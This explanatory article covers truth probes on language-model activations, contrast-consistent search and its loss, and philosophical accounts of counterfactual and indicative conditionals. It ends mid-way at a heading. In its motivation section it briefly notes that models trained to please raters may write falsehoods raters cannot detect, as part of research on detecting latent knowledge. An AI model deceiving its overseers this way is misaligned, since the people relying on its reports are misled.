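# What a truth feature should output on counterfactual, hypothetical and normative statements

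## What is a truth feature, and which statements make trouble for it?

A truth feature is a quantity that researchers compute from a language model's internal activations to track whether a statement is true. Language models learn to predict text, and what they write is an uncertain guide to what they have learned, because they can repeat a popular mistake or give the answer their users would like to hear. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore looked for signs of truth in the activations instead. They have had a good deal of success with easily checked facts, such as the location of Paris. It is much less clear what a truth feature should output when a statement concerns something that never happened, holds only inside a story, or says that an act is wrong.

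### Activations, probes and truth directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each. We can treat each list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and ask whether some boundary separates the points for true sentences from the points for false ones.

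A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from the activations. Poulis and colleagues give the model a sentence and record the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtract the average over all training sentences, which leaves a vector h. The probe's score is then

σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

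Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, w · h multiplies each weight by the matching activation and adds the results, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true sentences score near 1 and false ones near 0. The vector w is the truth direction. Shifting h along w raises the score, while shifting it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) equivalently defines the truth direction as the line perpendicular to the flat surface that separates true from false. Researchers often measure a probe's success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

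The idea that a property like truth corresponds to a direction is an assumption. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list properties for which it fails, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. They also describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black stones against white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The information was there, but researchers had looked for it under the wrong description. Something similar could easily happen with truth. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the property and set of test data. So "the truth direction" is shorthand for a direction that separated certain true sentences from certain false ones at one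 place in one model.

### Finding the direction with labels

The obvious method is to collect sentences that people have already marked true or false and fit a probe to them. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) did this with short, unambiguous sentences about things like cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. It also introduced mass-mean probing, which takes the difference between the average activations of the true and false sentences as the direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that this method is reasonably accurate, that logistic regression (the method with the σ above) is somewhat more accurate, and that both are most accurate in the middle layers.

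Such a probe might be detecting only wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training a second classifier on the words of each sentence, without the activations. After training on sentences about cities and their negations, the wording classifier scored 0.50, or chance, on negated sentences about Spanish translations, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. That is good evidence that the probes detect something beyond phrasing. The probes did worse when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", scoring 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter version. The wording classifier scored 0.00 on this test, presumably because the same words now went with the opposite label.

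Poulis and colleagues found the same kind of reversal. In layers 4 to 10 of their Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated sentences almost perfectly backwards. The problem was gone by the middle layers, but the probe still failed there on sentences that require counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names). Asking the model whether a sentence was correct also changed the direction that a new probe found. So even for statements with uncontroversial answers, a truth direction is not fully universal.

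Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one mechanism by which a model that only predicts text could learn to separate true from false. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that registers whether the text so far is true can predict the rest better. They built a one-layer toy model that first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. This account explains a feature that tracks the reliability of the surrounding text, which is close to truth on encyclopaedia sentences but perhaps less close elsewhere.

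### Contrast-consistent search

Labels come from people, so a probe trained on them may learn what people believe, including their errors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They hypothesized that few other features in a model follow this rule.

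1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with each answer: "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". This is a contrast pair.
2. Give the two halves to the model separately and record the activations for each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" half, and do the same for the "No" halves. Otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the last word.
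4. Score both halves with one linear probe. Call the score of the "Yes" half p and the score of the "No" half q.
5. Adjust the probe until the average loss over all pairs is as small as possible.

The loss for one pair is

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two scores sum to one, as probabilities for a statement and its negation should. On its own it has a lazy solution, which is to score everything 0.5. The second term penalises that, because it is small only if at least one half scores near zero. For the Paris pair, some possible scores work out like this:

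| p ("Yes") | q ("No") | (1 − p − q)² | min(p, q)² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get an answer from a trained probe, Burns and colleagues average p and 1 − q. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is that Paris is in France. The last row of the table gives 0.15, so the answer is that Paris is not in France, yet the loss is the same. CCS sorts statements into two groups but leaves open which group is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels. They also sketched a way to identify the false group without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, and the group it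 falls into is the false one.

The min term matters for any statement less clear-cut than the Paris example. Burns and colleagues read it as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. It adds 0.25 to the loss when a probe gives 0.5 to both halves of a pair, even where 0.5 would be the sensible answer. The term is also lopsided, since two scores of 0.6 give a total loss of 0.40 and two scores of 0.4 only 0.20. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this asymmetry in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) analysed the loss on Llama-2-7b and found that the min term contributed most, while the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, contributed rather little. With the min term alone the probe got 98% of the city sentences right, and with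 the consistency term alone 70%. They found that the min term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, so it tends to find prominent features.

In 2022, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put absurd question-and-answer pairs before the real question. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed able to find the correct answer even when a model's output was wrong, although prefixes with correct answers had similar effects, so the falsehoods may not have caused UnifiedQA's drop. Researchers now use CCS as a baseline and a starting point for variants, but later work showed that it isn't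 a dependable way to find truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest CCS loss, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that CCS and related methods mostly follow whichever feature is most prominent.

### Why anyone wants such a feature

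Researchers want a truth feature for questions whose answers people cannot check. Burns and colleagues note that a model trained to imitate human text learns human misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may learn to write falsehoods the raters cannot detect. The problem gets worse as models become more capable, since they will answer harder questions. Canavan and colleagues give the example of catching AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice, a case where nobody can supply labels.

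Farquhar and colleagues say a model "knows" something as shorthand for its weights encoding that real-world information. The hope is that a probe could read this information directly. According to Burns and colleagues, the model must be capable of judging the statement and must actually do so while it processes the text. They admit that it is unclear when either condition holds. They restrict their method to questions with a well-defined answer and leave the rest to future work.

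Researchers test truth features on statements that people can check, but want to use them on statements that people can't. This mismatch is a bigger problem for some kinds of statement than for others.

### Settled and unsettled statements

A statement is settled if people can check its truth now or will be able to later, and unsettled otherwise. "It will rain in Oslo next Tuesday" is settled because people will be able to check the weather that day. A claim about a new material is also settled if someone will eventually make the material and measure it, even if no living chemist could predict the result. A statement can be unsettled even when there is a fact about whether it is true. "Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon" is unsettled because, although it is presumably either true or false, nobody will ever find out which.

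With a hard but settled statement one can wait and then mark the feature right or wrong. With an unsettled one there is nothing to wait for. Some statements also cause trouble although everyone can agree on all the relevant facts. Five examples cover most of the ground:

- "The city of Paris is in France." The only unclear thing here is whether a high score reflects the fact itself or the near-universal opinion that it is a fact, since the two never come apart.
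- "If Ann had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads." Ann never tossed the coin and nobody else did before it was melted down, so there was no landing to make the sentence true or false.
- "Suppose that Paris is in Italy. The Eiffel Tower is in Italy." The second sentence is false of the real world, but anyone who accepts the supposition and leaves the tower in Paris should accept it.
- "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." Readers of Tolkien will call this true, yet there was never any such person, ring or place.
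- "It is wrong to break a promise just because keeping it has become inconvenient." Most people would agree, but no measurement shows that an act is wrong, and philosophers dispute whether moral sentences state facts at all.

The Frodo sentence comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as an example of "fictional truth". The paper lists fictional truth alongside "ethical truth" and three more ordinary kinds.

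### Three separate questions

There are three different reasons to be unsure whether the number a truth feature gives for one of these statements is right. We may not know whether the statement has a truth value, whose or which truth the number reflects, or how one could find out.

The coin and promise sentences may not have truth values. Philosophers call a sentence truth-apt if it can be true or false. If the coin sentence is neither, then scores near 1 and near 0 are both mistakes, and improving the probe would not help, because the problem is requiring a true-or-false verdict. Canavan and colleagues had to take a position on this when they mixed school mathematics with contested political claims. They decided that a good method should give the political claims intermediate scores, but the label-free methods they tried were about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. That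 result counts as a failure only given their decision about the target, which is reasonable but was not based on data.

The facts in the Eiffel Tower and Frodo examples are not in dispute, but each example has two correct answers: one for truth in context (what holds given the supposition or the story) and one for actual-world truth. A probe's designer has to say which one the score represents. The choice has practical effects because premises in the surrounding text can shift a probe's score. It can also be unclear whose view of the truth a probe tracks. Farquhar and colleagues added a line to film reviews saying, at random, that a character called Alice thought the review positive or negative. CCS and the other label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. The "ethical truth" of Ying and colleagues consists of behaviour "generally recognized as ethical",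 so a probe trained on it could be tracking common opinion. The model's own view, common opinion and truth in context are all candidate truth features, because each may fit the available labels and the consistency conditions. They agree on "Paris is in France", so a perfect score on plain facts can't show which one a probe tracks.

We may be unable to find out whether a feature's output is right even when the other two questions have good answers. The statement about Caesar's hairs has a truth value, and we can stipulate that the feature should report the actual world, but no observation will ever show whether a score of 0.8 was too high. Any evidence has to come from something other than the outcome, such as how the feature behaves on related statements or how the model uses the feature. Canavan and colleagues warn that where true labels are missing, an inadequate method can go unnoticed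 until it fails badly.

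## Do counterfactuals have truth values that a feature could report?

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if things had been different, with an "if" part (the antecedent) and a "then" part (the consequent). Most people would call "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" true of a dry match in ordinary air, even if the match is still in its box. "If Ann had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads" has the same grammar, but most people would hesitate to call it true or false. A truth feature has to output some number for both sentences. Which number is right depends on what makes a counterfactual true, and philosophers disagree about that.

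The match shows why this is difficult. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, the match is dry and there isn't too much wind, so anyone who accepts the sentence is holding those facts fixed. They can't hold every actual fact fixed, because the match did not light. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, Nelson Goodman suggested in 1947 that we keep only the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. But he saw no way to define those except as the facts that would still hold if someone struck it. That makes the definition circular, because it relies on another counterfactual. Stalnaker (1968) added the puzzle that many counterfactuals look like ordinary empirical claims, yet we can gather evidence only in the actual world.

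### Closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker's solution uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In the version Zucchi gives in *Language and logic*, a conditional is true if its consequent is true in one selected world, the one where the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true because in the closest world where I strike the match, there is still oxygen and the match is still dry, so it lights. "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false because the match doesn't light in the closest world where I strike it in such a room. In both sentences the antecedent and the consequent are actually false, since I never struck the match and it never lit. So a model could have perfect information about whether each part is true and still be unable to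 work out whether the whole conditional is true.

David Lewis, writing in 1973, allowed for ties. On his account a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all of the closest worlds where the antecedent is true. (His full definition asks for a world with both the antecedent and the consequent that is closer than any world with the antecedent and without the consequent. He needed this because sometimes there is no closest world. If a one-inch line had been longer than an inch, how long would it have been? Whatever length you name, a slightly shorter one would have been a smaller change.)

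The two accounts disagree about Ann's coin. If the coin is fair and the toss is a matter of chance, nothing about Ann, the coin or the laws of physics favours either result. The closest worlds where she tosses it therefore include some where it lands heads and some where it lands tails. On Lewis's account, it is then false that the coin would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails.

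Stalnaker can't say this, since he allows only one selected world. He treats the tie as vagueness in the notion of similarity. Each way of making the notion precise picks out a single closest world. The coin lands heads in some of those worlds and tails in others, so the sentence about heads is indeterminate. But "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true however we make the notion precise. The general principle, which Stalnaker accepted and Lewis rejected, is called conditional excluded middle: either C would have been the case if A had been, or C would not have been the case if A had been.

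Ordinary judgements of probability count against Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, most speakers think it 50% likely that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads if flipped, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. The coin couldn't have landed both ways, so the two probabilities add up to 100%, and the probability that both sentences are false is zero. Someone certain that Lewis is right should answer 0% for each sentence. Denying both sentences also sounds odd. *Talking about worlds* notes that Lewis conceded this about a similar example, in which the composers Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. It sounds like a contradiction to deny that Bizet would have been Italian and also deny that he would not have been.

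Lewis's best reply concerns the word "might". "If Ann had tossed this coin, it might have landed tails" seems true, and it seems to conflict with the claim that it would have landed heads. Lewis thought the conflict was real, because he took "it might have landed tails" to mean "it is not the case that it would have landed some other way". If we add conditional excluded middle, "might" becomes equivalent to "would", and a coin that might have landed tails would have landed tails. That is absurd, so we have to reject one of the two principles. Stalnaker rejected Lewis's reading of "might". On his reading, the sentence means that for all we know, the coin would have landed tails. This is plausible, because "It's raining and it might not be raining" sounds just as bad, even though it can rain without anyone being certain of it.

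Excluded middle has a harder problem. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz imagine 100 identical fair coins that nobody ever flips. If the principle holds, there seems to be one answer to how all 100 would have landed, perhaps tails for the first, heads for the second, and so on. But the coins are identical, so nothing about them could explain why some would have landed heads and others tails. The answer would have to consist of bare facts about what would have happened, which philosophers call counterfacts, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn them.

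Stalnaker's appeal to indeterminacy avoids this only in part. Todd and colleagues point out that his followers still accept that one of the two sentences about each coin is true. If either sentence could be true only because of a counterfact, then there are counterfacts, and denying this means rejecting a very simple step of logic. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* accepts the principle and its consequences, including the falsity of physicalism (roughly, the view that everything is physical). In *Contra counterfactism*, the philosopher Alan Hájek rejects the belief in counterfacts.

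Todd and colleagues also question the linguistic evidence for excluded middle. "I doubt that the coin would have landed heads" seems to mean the same as "I believe that the coin would not have landed heads". But "I don't think that Sam is at home" likewise seems to mean "I think that Sam is not at home", and nobody infers from this that everyone has an opinion about everything. A two-year-old has no opinion about whether Homer was a real person, and sentences like these stop seeming equivalent once someone mentions that possibility. This seems a good answer to the evidence about negation, but it doesn't explain the 50% judgement.

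### What counts as close

Both accounts also need to say which worlds are close. Suppose that President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack and never pressed it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. Yet a world where he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the missiles looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does. In 1979 Lewis responded by ranking the criteria for closeness. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching as much of actual history exactly as possible, and then by avoiding small violations. Rough similarity after the event counts for little or nothing. The short circuit would require a small violation of law and gain only rough similarity, so the world with the war is closer.

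Another coin example is a problem for Lewis's ranking. You decline a bet on heads, someone tosses the coin anyway, and it lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true, but only if we keep the actual result fixed, and the ranking gives that kind of fact little weight. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases, but they show that a counterfactual about a chance event can seem perfectly true. Ann's coin is harder because there was no toss whose result we could keep fixed.

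The facts we hold fixed also depend on the conversation. If we are discussing Caesar's brutality, it sounds right to say that he would have used the atom bomb had he been in charge during the Korean War, but if we are discussing his weapons, it sounds right to say that he would have used catapults. A probe's score depends only on the sentence and the text before it. If that text leaves open what to hold fixed, a confident score in either direction is a mistake on both Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek goes further and argues that both "the most" and "similar" cause structural problems for any account based on the most similar worlds.

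### Changing one variable in a causal model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced similarity with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that state how some of them depend on others. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) sets out his procedure in three steps. Suppose an exam mark equals 40, plus 5 for each hour of study, plus a term u for everything else about the student. Ben studied for four hours and got 66. What would he have got with six hours?

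1. Infer the background. Four hours account for 60 of Ben's marks, so his u is 6.
2. Change the variable. Set his hours to six and ignore whatever normally determines how long he studies.
3. Recompute. 40 + 30 + 6 = 76.

The u of 6 makes this a counterfactual about Ben. If u averages zero, we would predict 70 for an unknown student who studied for six hours, and the extra six marks come from what we learned about Ben in the actual world. This answers Stalnaker's puzzle about evidence fairly well.

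We learn nothing about Ann's coin from the first step of Pearl's procedure. We could write the result of a toss as a function of background conditions, such as how hard she would have flicked the coin, but she never flicked it, so what we observe fits heads and tails equally well. Carrying both possibilities through the other two steps gives heads with probability 0.5. Each way of filling in the background conditions still gives one definite result. Lewis and Stalnaker disagreed about whether there is a correct way to fill them in for a toss that never happened, and Pearl's procedure doesn't settle that question.

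Scientists often proceed as if counterfactuals had truth values. The Rubin causal model, which is standard in medicine and economics, assigns each patient one outcome with the treatment and one without it, although nobody can observe both. Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, argues that the model therefore presupposes conditional excluded middle, and that defenders of the principle could offer a new argument for accepting it, namely that a successful science depends on it. The 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics recognised work based on this model, so the science is successful, but it is less clear that it needs the principle. A trial compares average outcomes across groups of patients, and those averages might make sense even if there is no fact about how a particular patient would have done.

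A common objection to Pearl's account is that its equations are disguised counterfactuals. Saying that the mark depends on hours of study seems to mean saying what the mark would be if the hours were different, which leads back to Goodman's circle. The best reply is probably to stop aiming for a full definition. A causal model is still useful because it specifies exactly what to hold fixed, which "most similar" does not.

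The procedure also works best for simple antecedents. Suppose a light is on only when two switches are in the same position, and both are up. "If either switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off" is easy to evaluate, since we lower one switch and leave the other alone. "If switch A and switch B weren't both up, the light would be off" has a logically equivalent antecedent, but it leaves open which switch to lower, or whether to lower both. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people typically found the either-or sentence much more acceptable. So a probe that gave the two sentences different scores might correctly match human judgement, even though it would break a rule of ordinary logic.

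### Are most counterfactuals false?

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, agrees with Lewis about the untossed coin and takes the reasoning much further. He starts from two stories by Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, someone runs off with it before they can look, and they disagree about how it landed. One of them is right, although nobody will know which. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thinks neither of them is right in the second story, while Hájek thinks both are wrong, because claiming that a chance process would have gone one particular way amounts to denying that it was a chance process.

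Even if the coin had only a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails, Hájek would still call it false that it would have landed heads. According to quantum mechanics, almost everything has some tiny chance of going differently. A billiard ball could, for example, tunnel through the ball it was about to hit. So Hájek also counts it as false that the second ball would roll if the first one hit it, and he says the same of most everyday counterfactuals.

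One natural response is that a very high chance is good enough for "would". Hájek shows that this leads to a contradiction:

1. Imagine 100 million tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.999999, and suppose that this chance is high enough for "would".
2. Then toss 1 would land heads, toss 2 would land heads, and so on for every toss.
3. If each of these things would happen, all of them would happen together. So every one of the 100 million tosses would land heads.
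4. But the chance of getting only heads is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it is almost certain that at least one toss would land tails.
5. By the rule in step 1, at least one toss would therefore land tails, which contradicts step 3.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, since we can choose a more biased coin and more tosses. We have to give up either the principle in step 3, which both Stalnaker and Lewis accept, or the rule that a high chance is enough, which Hájek rejects.

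The contradiction refutes the rule, but it doesn't show that everyday counterfactuals are false, because a sentence can fail to be true without being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply along these lines by Alexander Kocurek, who holds that Hájek's argument shows only that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled, roughly as some philosophers think claims about a chancy future are. This seems the best reply, because it fits the 50% judgement about coins and doesn't need counterfacts. Another reply is that speakers ignore remote quantum possibilities, so the sentences are true in everyday conversation. Its defenders then have to explain what happens when someone mentions the physics, which hasn't changed.

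Hájek thinks most of the counterfactuals we use are false but reasonable to assert. If he is right, people who label the match sentence "true" are recording that it is reasonable to assert, and a probe that fits their labels perfectly would track that rather than truth. The probe would score the sentence near 1, while a feature that tracked truth would score it near 0, and testing the probe against the same labels could not reveal the error.

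### What this does to contrast pairs

CCS requires each statement together with its negation, and a counterfactual has two candidate negations. We can put "not" in the consequent, as in "If Ann had tossed this coin, it would not have landed heads", or deny the whole sentence, as in "It is not the case that if Ann had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads". Conditional excluded middle makes the two equivalent whenever the antecedent is possible. On Lewis's account, the first is false and the second is true.

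Let p be the score for "it would have landed heads" and q the score for its negation. If a probe reported exactly what each account implies, the CCS loss formula would give these results:

| What the probe reports | p | q for "tails" | Loss | q for "it is not the case that ..." | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's or Hájek's verdict | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Stalnaker's "indeterminate", scored as 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
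| The chance of heads if tossed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| An arbitrary verdict for heads | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The 0.5 in Stalnaker's row is a convention, because he calls the counterfactual "indeterminate" and doesn't assign it a number. The 0.5 in the chance row is the conditional probability of heads given a toss.

With "tails" as the negation, the loss reaches zero only if the probe gives a firm verdict for one side, and none of these accounts supports one. Even if counterfacts existed, a probe that gave a firm verdict would be guessing. Lewis's answer has the highest loss, four times that of the two answers of 0.5. Negating the whole sentence instead reduces Lewis's loss to zero, but the min term still adds 0.25 for a probe that reports 0.5.

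If the coin is biased so that the chance of heads is 0.9, a probe that reports chances scores 0.9 and 0.1 and has a loss of only 0.01. Its loss is greatest when the coin is fair. A probe that follows Lewis or Hájek has a loss of 1 on the tails pair however biased the coin is, as long as tails is possible.

Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are even harder to score. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so there is no possible world in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes did it. Lewis and Stalnaker both count every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent as trivially true, because no world could make it false. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have been famous" and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would not have been famous" would then both be true. The correct scores would be 1 and 1, and the loss would be 2, the highest that the formula allows.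 Many philosophers reject Lewis and Stalnaker's view because some of these sentences seem plainly false. A designer who includes such sentences in a dataset takes a side in this dispute, intentionally or not.

CCS often uses questions with "Yes" and "No" as the two answers, and "No" doesn't specify which negation is meant. Todd and colleagues observe that a plain "No" to "If the coin had been flipped, would it have landed heads?" comes across as "No, it would not have landed heads", so the designer may get the tails version without choosing it. The full denial is unambiguous, but Todd and colleagues call such sentences somewhat stilted, because conditionals don't naturally occur under a direct "not". A language model has presumably read few of them, so a strange score on one might only reflect unfamiliar wording.

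This puts pressure on the probe but doesn't prove that it will go wrong. CCS minimises the average loss over a whole dataset with a single set of weights. If 10 pairs out of 1,000 concern untossed coins, a probe that scores (0, 0) on those ten adds only 0.01 to the average, and one that scores (0.5, 0.5) adds 0.0025. CCS will probably choose a direction that separates the other 990 pairs well, whatever that direction outputs for the coins.

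The pressure is much stronger in a dataset made up mostly of such pairs. A probe could then reach a loss near zero by giving every "heads" sentence a score near 1 and every "tails" sentence a score near 0. CCS subtracts the averages before training, but this prevents that solution only if "heads" always comes in the same half of the pair. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest loss. For 100 untossed coins, the probe's scores would amount to claiming that all of them would have landed heads, which has a chance of about one in 10³⁰.

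A designer can avoid much of the trouble by stating the chance in the sentence. If the coin is fair, "If Ann had tossed this coin, the chance of heads would have been one half" is true on Lewis's, Stalnaker's and Hájek's accounts. Both negations of it are false, so a probe that gets it right has a loss of zero. But users of a truth feature may still want to know whether the coin would have landed heads, which this sentence doesn't tell them.

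### How language models handle counterfactuals

A feature can report on counterfactuals only if the model handles them sensibly. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) describe an early test of this, run in 2022 on five models that are now far out of date. They gave each model a sentence such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", followed by "Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. One control began "Because cats are carnivores". Another kept the vegetarian sentence but began the next one with "In reality", which made "fish" the right answer again. The figures show the percentage of about 10,700 computer-generated items in which a model gave the higher probability to the "cabbages" type of ending.

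| Model | "If cats were vegetarians" (should be high) | "Because cats are carnivores" (should be low) | "If cats were vegetarians ... In reality" (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 14.3 | 39.4 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 26.5 | 57.3 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 15.6 | 58.1 |

All five models favored "cabbages" more after the counterfactual than after the sentence about carnivores. For every model except GPT-3, adding "In reality" made little difference. Those models were mostly responding to the nearby word "vegetarians". GPT-3 did better, although on a smaller set of hand-written items its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

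A further experiment replaced "cats" with "pets", so that general knowledge gave no help. After "If the pets were vegetarians", a reader can infer that the pets are not vegetarians and should expect people to feed them fish. GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of the generated items, compared with 32.2% after "Because the pets are vegetarians". Without either opening, it preferred "fish" in 73.8%. GPT-3 was therefore sensitive to the difference between "if" and "because", but the word "vegetarians" made it more likely to favour "cabbages" even when the grammar implied "fish". Li and colleagues also found that models with a stronger grasp of a fact were better at setting it aside when a counterfactual required this. They suggest that frequent exposure to the topic in training might explain both.

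The percentages are out of date, but the controls are still useful. A truth probe could give "If cats were vegetarians, families would feed them cabbages" a high score just because "vegetarians" and "cabbages" go together. Ruling this out requires sentences with the same words and the opposite truth value, as in the "In reality" condition. Even then, passing would show only that a model can work out what holds under a supposition. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of words, so their results don't show whether any of the models represented the whole conditional as true.

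Miller and colleagues tested something closer to Pearl's procedure. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of numbers. Each sequence contained pairs x and y with y = βx + u, where the network had to work out β from the examples and u varied from pair to pair. The sequence then pointed to one pair and gave a new value x′, and the network had to predict what y would have been for that pair. The correct answer is

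βx′ + (y − βx).

The part in brackets is u, the background that Pearl's first step recovers, and the rest is the change and the recomputation.

The transformers learned to do this with nearly the lowest possible error. Three older types of network also learned it, but a 12-layer transformer was the most accurate and needed the fewest examples. The ability depended on attention, the part of a transformer that copies information from one position to another. Without attention layers, the error stayed as large as the variance of the answers, which is no better than always guessing the average. Spreading the same eight attention heads over more layers reduced the error, and so did more varied training data. Miller and colleagues got similar results with some non-linear equations. They also tested models on simulated dynamical systems, and offer the results as preliminary evidence that models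 could continue a story under a changed assumption.

These small networks were trained for one task, so the results show that the architecture can carry out Pearl's three steps. They don't show whether a large language model does so when it reads about Ann. Miller and colleagues' analysis also assumes that x and y together determine u exactly, so once the network has learned β, there is one correct prediction to compare with its output. Ann never tossed her coin, so there is no y, and even a network that had learned the procedure perfectly would have no u to recover.

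## What number should a feature give to an "if" statement?

"If Ann had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads" is about a toss that everyone knows didn't happen. People also use "if" when they don't know whether the condition holds. For example, someone has rolled a fair die under a cup, and you say "If it landed on an even number, it landed on a six". Philosophers call this an indicative conditional. Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, separates the two kinds by what the speaker takes for granted. Looking at a carpet that is plainly not red, she can trust her eyes and say that if it had been red, it would have matched the curtains. She can also allow that her eyes may be wrong and say that if it is red, she has gone colour-blind.

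We know all the chances in the die example, so the facts are not in dispute. Even so, 1/6, 1/3 and 2/3 could each be defended as the right score for the sentence.

### One third or two thirds?

Let A be "the die landed even" and B be "the die landed six". The simplest account of "if A, B" is the material conditional, which logicians use in mathematical proofs. It is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case, so it means "the die did not land even, or it landed six". That is true for rolls of 1, 3, 5 and 6, so its probability is 2/3.

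Most people would say 1/3 instead. They ignore the odd numbers and count one six among three even numbers. Frank Ramsey described this way of thinking in a passage published in 1931, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes. Two people who argue about "if p, q" while unsure of p add p hypothetically to what they know, and then argue about q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. In 1965 Ernest Adams turned it into a numerical rule, Adams's thesis, on which a simple conditional is acceptable to the degree that B is probable given A:

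P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The material conditional also becomes more probable as A becomes less probable. Suppose we load the die so that it lands odd 90% of the time and the three even numbers remain equally likely. The probability of "not even, or six" rises to about 0.93, while the probability of a six given an even number is still 1/3. In Edgington's example, a voter who is 90% sure that Labour will lose an election would, on this reading, have to be at least 90% sure that if Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service. But the voter can firmly reject that conditional without inconsistency.

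The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the material conditional by arguing that such sentences are true but misleading to say. Someone who knows that John is in the bar can truthfully, if unhelpfully, say that he is in the bar or the library. Edgington replies by imagining an opinion poll, where people only report what they believe. The person who knows where John is would say yes when asked whether he is in the bar or the library, but the voter would still say no to the sentence about Labour and the health service. This seems a good reply, because Grice's defence relies on what is helpful to say, and that doesn't matter in the poll.

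### Lewis's triviality proof
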